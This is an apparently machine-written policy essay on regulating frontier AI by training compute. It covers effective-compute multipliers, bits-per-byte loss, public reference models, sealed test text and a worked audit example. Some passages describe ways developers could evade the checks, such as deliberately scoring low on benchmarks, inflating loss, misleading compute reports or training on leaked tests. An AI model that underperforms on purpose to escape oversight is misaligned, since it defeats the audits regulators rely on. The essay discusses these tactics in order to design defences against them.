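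The drawback is that the law applies the same average correction to every company. Suppose the correction after three years is 27-fold, which lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 operations, and two companies each use 3 × 10^24. One has improved its methods 9-fold and the other 81-fold, so their models have effective compute of 2.7 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26. The law covers neither model, although the second exceeds the original threshold in effective compute. If Anthropic is as efficient as McCandlish believes, companies like it would benefit most from the use of an average.

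The regulator would also be working from last year's models, and OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster within a few months of 2026. To reduce disputes, a legislature could write the schedule into the statute, for example by halving the threshold every year. That would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. If the true gain were 3-fold a year, the threshold would by then be about 3.4 times too high, but developers could look up the threshold for any future year and nobody would have to measure anything. A legislature that preferred a measured correction would need reference models that anyone could rerun.

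Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to identify the most capable models, or with the number of users to identify the most widely used ones. Compute can determine the requirements that apply during training, such as protection against theft, and tests can determine those that apply before release, when there is a model to test.

To cover capable models trained with less compute than the threshold, the law could also include any finished model that scores as high on a set of public benchmarks as a model it already covers. For example, a threshold set between the training compute of Grok 4 and that of the equally capable GPT-5 would cover only Grok 4, but the benchmark rule would add GPT-5. However, the rule would apply too late to protect a model during training, and a developer with no customers to lose could deliberately score low on the benchmarks.

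Effective compute could be useful here as evidence. For example, a developer contesting the EU's presumption of systemic risk could submit its efficiency figures, along with the reference runs and test text behind them. A company has an incentive to disclose these data when it must earn an exemption, but to withhold them under an effective-compute trigger.

A committee of the California State Assembly added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier draft of SB 53 to avoid burdening small start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. Revenue is easy to audit and hard to disguise, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts training. But revenue doesn't measure what a particular model can do, and a company could raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before selling anything.

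A test based on spending would catch that company. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 running at half its top speed, $1 billion buys about 10^27 operations. A developer could divide that among twenty models of 5 × 10^25 operations each and never cross a threshold of 10^26. A company-wide total would also include the compute spent on experiments, which produce efficient methods but are left out of the European count. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research, even though a single run is less informative than it used to be. However, a total doesn't identify which model to examine, and a company that uses its chips mainly to serve customers would appear to be doing research unless auditors could separate the two uses.

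Biden's revoked order contained a version of this test for hardware. As Ansari describes it, companies that rented out computing power had to report clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second over fast connections. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at top speed. At half speed, such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, so the government got some warning whatever method the customer used. Ansari takes the order as proof that officials can administer compute reporting, but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead officials.

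California is considering rules that depend less on any single training run. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and use. This would settle which companies are covered, but it would put the same basic duties on a five-person start-up as on OpenAI. The state would also gain the power to cap the development of AI that designs its own successors.

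Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that takes up that last idea. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs can devote to self-improving AI, and the state's emergency services office would reset the limits every quarter. Auditors could check the share from records of chip use. Deciding which five labs are moving fastest is harder. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still could not determine whether the company's pace had risen 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The state would have to rank several companies, and the lab in fifth place would have an incentive to rank lower.

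## Public reference models and shared test sets

California would struggle to identify the lab in fifth place partly because each lab measures progress in its own way. Even for the loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI published, only the slopes can be compared. A shared public standard would specify the unit, the test text, the reference recipe and the conditions for capability tests, and would require an error range for every result. Two auditors who applied it to the same model should get nearly the same figure.

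### Bits per byte

The unit is the easiest thing to fix. Companies usually report loss per token in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. That figure changes with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Bytes avoid this, because the number of bytes in a file is the same for every model. (One byte stores one English letter or keyboard symbol.) The conversion is

bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × 0.693)

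where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which turns nats into bits. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4.0 bytes. It loses 0.225 nats on each byte, or 0.325 bits per byte. A second model predicts text exactly as well, but its tokens average 4.4 bytes. It also scores 0.325 bits per byte, yet its loss per token is 0.99 nats, 10% higher, and the tokenizer accounts for all of the difference.

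Real tokenizers differ by much more than 10%. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a blog post by a company that sells a coding tool, counted the tokens in a 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The file was 681 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 for Claude's newest tokenizer. If two models using these tokenizers both had a loss of 0.225 nats per byte on that file, their losses per token would be 0.95 and 0.55 nats. The ratio of token counts is 1.73 for this file and about 1.4 for English prose.

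Claude's previous tokenizer cut the same file into 898 tokens. A company that moved from the old tokenizer to the new one would see its loss per token on such files fall by 24%, even though its predictions had not improved. Anthropic's published loss fell by 19% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its best internal model of November 2026, so readers of any loss curve covering that long a period need to know which unit it uses.

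When Davidmanheim raised the tokenizer problem, three people at OpenAI answered that adjusting for it was not hard. The arithmetic is simple, and Ivanov did it for his 19 models. But a standard would also have to specify how much text the model is given before it starts predicting, since more context lowers the loss. It would also have to require that the tokenizer can reproduce the text exactly, because a model whose tokenizer dropped blank lines would have less to predict.

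### A reference curve that anyone can rerun

The custodian of the standard, some body with no stake in the results, would choose a public training recipe, including the code, the text, the settings and a rule for tuning at each size. It would then train models with it at five sizes and score them. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

| Operations | Loss, in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.797 |
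| 10^22 | 0.623 |
| 10^23 | 0.499 |
| 10^24 | 0.412 |
| 10^25 | 0.350 |

At Heim and Koessler's price, the five runs would cost about $7.8 million, including $7 million for the largest. The custodian would pay this once, and developers would not need their own reference runs.

The floor of the curve is much easier to estimate when the reference runs span a wide range of sizes. The numbers in the table come from a curve with a floor of 0.20 and a steepness of 0.15. A curve with a floor of 0.16 and a steepness of 0.13 can also pass through the smallest and largest runs, but it misses the middle run by about 0.009, which a careful test can detect. When the reference runs are only a hundredfold apart, as in the earlier two-run example, the wrong floor is much harder to detect.

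The custodian should publish the weights of all five models as well as the recipe. Anyone could then score them on new text in an afternoon, without paying for the training again, and the curve could be recomputed on a new test set whenever the old one was no longer useful.

### Sealed text

The test text has to be newer than the training data of every model in the comparison, so that no model has trained on it. The custodian might collect new code, scientific papers and ordinary prose every three months and keep them sealed until an audit.

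Ivanov's study of open models, which also used text newer than their training data, is the closest thing to a prototype. He published his code but, for copyright reasons, not the text. Other researchers can run his collection scripts, which may not return identical data, or ask him for the original text. That is reasonable for a forum post, but a regulator would need a custodian to buy the rights to existing text or commission new text.

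The test set also has to be large, and OpenAI's is not. Suppose the difference in loss between two models has a standard deviation of 0.06 bits per byte across documents. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.002 with 900 documents and 0.001 with 3,600, and the latter gives a 95% range of about ±0.002. Scoring both models on the same documents reduces the variation in the difference, because an unusually hard document raises both losses.

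Fresh text also poses a problem because AI models now write much of it. A model probably predicts text from related models better than text from a competitor's models, so a test set full of code written by Claude would inflate Claude's score. The custodian could favour material that people demonstrably produced, such as transcripts of court hearings, or pay programmers to write code without AI help, though both options are expensive.

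### Capability tests at a fixed running cost

Loss doesn't measure changes made after pretraining, so the standard would also need a score for the finished model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is the obvious starting point, but it doesn't limit how much text a model can generate while working on a task.

A standard could follow METR's suggestion and score each model at several budgets, such as one, ten and a hundred minutes of an H100 chip's time per question. Chip time would be a better unit than dollars or tokens. Companies set their own prices, and tokens differ in length and take more computation in larger models. Auditors would have to agree on the chip and on how heavily to use it, but engineers can specify both.

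Because the index can be calculated even when some results are missing, the custodian could replace a leaked benchmark with a new one. But two auditors who used different benchmarks could get different scores, so the standard would have to specify the benchmarks for each period.

Epoch AI already publishes error ranges, and they are wide. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. At roughly four index points per doubling of effective compute, that range covers a factor of 3.3, which is almost as wide as a fourfold trigger. The difference between two models may be more certain than either score, because a misjudged benchmark affects both. Even so, loss on a large sealed text is much more precise than the index, although it describes less of the model.

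To convert an index score into effective compute, the custodian would also have to post-train its five reference models with a public recipe. Models that have only been pretrained do badly on tests made for assistants and agents, so comparing them with a finished product would greatly exaggerate the multiplier.

### One audit from start to finish

A company pretrains a model and freezes it. Before seeing any test text, the company gives the auditor a fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered a single weight. The auditor, who has an embedded evaluator's access, reads the training logs and finds that the run took 8 × 10^24 operations.

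The custodian published a fingerprint of the sealed text in advance, so nobody can swap the documents unnoticed. The custodian now gives the text to the auditor, who runs the frozen model on it using the company's own computers. The weights stay on site, and the company gets the text too late to train this model on it. The model's loss is 0.90 nats per token at 4.0 bytes per token, or 0.325 bits per byte. The auditor scores the five reference models on the same text and gets the numbers in the table above.

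The next step is the check for tricks that Larsen and colleagues suggest. After reading the training code, the auditor could briefly train copies of the company's model and the largest reference model on ordinary next-token prediction, giving both the same amount of training. If the company's model improved far more than the reference model, its loss had probably been worse than it needed to be, and the auditor would use the lower loss. Here both improve by about the same small amount.

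The reference model trained with 10^25 operations is 0.150 above the floor and the new model is 0.125 above it. The ratio is 1.2, and 1.2 raised to the power of 1/0.15 is about 3.4, so the model's effective compute is 3.4 × 10^25 operations. Dividing by the 8 × 10^24 operations in the logs gives a multiplier of 4.2.

The auditor then repeats the calculation with the score 0.002 higher and lower, and with floors of 0.19 and 0.21, about as far as the floor can move before the curve visibly misses the middle reference run. Effective compute ranges from 2.9 × 10^25 to 4.0 × 10^25 operations, and the multiplier from 3.7 to 5.0. The published result might read, "Effective compute 3.4 × 10^25 operations (2.9 to 4.0), relative to the 2026 reference recipe, on the fourth-quarter text." If the last model to go through safety tests had an effective compute of 9 × 10^24, the rise is between 3.2-fold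 and 4.4-fold. A company that tests whenever the top of that range reaches 4-fold would have to test this model.

Finally, the custodian publishes the text, where copyright allows. Anyone can then confirm that it matches the fingerprint and rescore the reference models. Outsiders must still trust the auditor's figures for the secret model's loss and the number of operations, but they can recalculate everything else.

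### What already exists

Several open projects could supply parts of this. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023, a family of models in eight sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the code, training text and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, along with its post-training recipes. Marin, which began at Stanford, runs its experiments in public, including the ones that fail. Companies such as DeepSeek publish weights but not their training text, so others cannot rerun their recipes.

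Two contests measure training methods directly. In AlgoPerf, the engineering consortium MLCommons times how long submitted training algorithms take to reach a set level of performance on several tasks, using identical hardware. The organisers choose variants of some tasks after submissions close, so entrants cannot tune their algorithms to those variants. The winner of the main track in 2024 was 28% faster than a well-tuned standard method. The nanoGPT speedrun, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, is an informal race to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips. The record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three in 2025.

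| Project | Largest run, by the usual formulas | What it lacks as a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2 × 10^22 operations | Every size trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is close to efficient for the largest model and far too much text for the small ones |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 1.2 × 10^24 | Few sizes, and no series of runs with the sole aim of fitting a curve |
| Marin (2025) | About 10^24 | Its team changed the text and settings partway through its first large run |
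| AlgoPerf (2024) | Small | Holds the model and the text fixed, and has no large language model among its tasks |
| nanoGPT speedrun | At most 2 × 10^19 | Counts minutes, so a trick that keeps chips busier wins even if it saves no operations |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | No training | Public benchmarks, no limit on running cost, and no reference recipe |

OLMo is the closest to a usable recipe, but someone would still have to freeze one version of it and run it at five sizes, which would be routine and not very expensive. The AlgoPerf organisers have already worked out contest rules, such as how much tuning each entrant may do, and a standard could copy a lot from them.

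### Promises so far

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* asked the leading labs to agree on shared safety principles. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) went further, calling for policies like OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*,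 the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. The accord includes outside audits, which could use a shared standard of measurement.

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the labs had agreed under the accord to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). Kaplan replied to Pachocki that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing".

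This is goodwill more than commitment. The OpenAI staff who replied to Davidmanheim also said the company was not making a specific proposal, and Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would adjudicate. They think a reasonable third party could "pretty easily" make a shared data set for all the leading companies. That seems right for the data set, but too optimistic if the job also includes providing a reference curve, an auditor with access to secret models, and someone to pay for both.

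The American and British AI institutes have so far concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, mostly by voluntary agreement with the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. That institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which would be a natural custodian of the reference models. NIST already sells reference materials, including jars of peanut butter with certified fat content, so that laboratories can check their instruments against a known sample. Five reference models with certified losses would be a similar product.

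### Where the standard could fail

Sealed text may leak through a careless custodian or a company that saves a copy during the audit. Using each set for one round and then publishing it limits the damage to that round. The custodian could also collect twice as much text as it needs and hold half back. A model that had trained on the leaked half would do suspiciously better on it than on the half held back. This would catch memorisation, but not a company that learned what kind of documents the custodian prefers and trained on similar ones. Changing the mixture of documents from quarter to quarter makes that less worthwhile.

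Benchmarks of ability are harder to protect, because good questions take experts months to write. Even if the questions never leak, a benchmark stops being useful once models score near the maximum. Understanding AI traces this pattern in MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be a sign of cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results. A custodian would have to keep buying new questions for as long as the standard lasted.

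The size of public runs is a more serious objection. The largest run in the table of open projects took about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American legal threshold, and some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. The custodian's run at 10^25 would narrow the gap, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than ten times that. But the curve has to reach the new model's effective compute, not its raw compute. Matching a model with 50 times the effective compute of the largest reference run would take a $350 million run, so the auditor would have to extrapolate. With floors of 0.19 and 0.21, the made-up curve would put that model at 41 and 63 times the largest reference run, respectively. An error of that size is tolerable for a safety trigger, but the extrapolation depends on the curve keeping its shape over a range where nobody has run the recipe.

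The best solution is to replace the reference before the extrapolation gets that long, which also addresses the complaint that references become outdated. Statisticians link an old price index to a new one by calculating both for the same year. The custodian could likewise train the old and new recipes at the same size and publish the ratio. If the 2028 recipe were 5 times as efficient as the 2026 one, a model with a multiplier of 3 against the 2028 recipe would have a multiplier of 15 against the 2026 one. Errors also multiply, so two links that are each 20% too high give a result 44% too high. Each link is also reliable only near the size at which the custodian measured it.

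An old reference model was also trained on text that predates some of the software, people and events in this quarter's documents, while a recent model's training text covers many of them. Some of the recent model's advantage would then come from newer information rather than a better method, and the multiplier would rise each year. Retraining the same recipe on new text every year would remove most of this effect. Doing this for the four smallest sizes costs about $0.8 million.

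Companies' main objection may be that rivals would learn too much. Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A standard could require less disclosure, since a safety trigger only needs the auditor to publish effective compute and its range. Effective compute is the operation count times a multiplier for the training method, so a competitor that saw 3.4 × 10^25 could not tell whether the company had used a very good method or a lot of chips. The auditor could keep the operation count and the multiplier confidential.

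Davidson, a forecaster, asks AI companies to publish how well their newest methods perform at last year's scale, because that would show how much progress could continue without more chips. His calculation requires the multiplier by itself, at a fixed scale, which is the number a company would most like to hide. The custodian could publish the average multiplier across several companies, a year late. That would help Davidson somewhat without helping competitors much, but with only a few companies in the average, each could subtract its own figure and learn something about the others.
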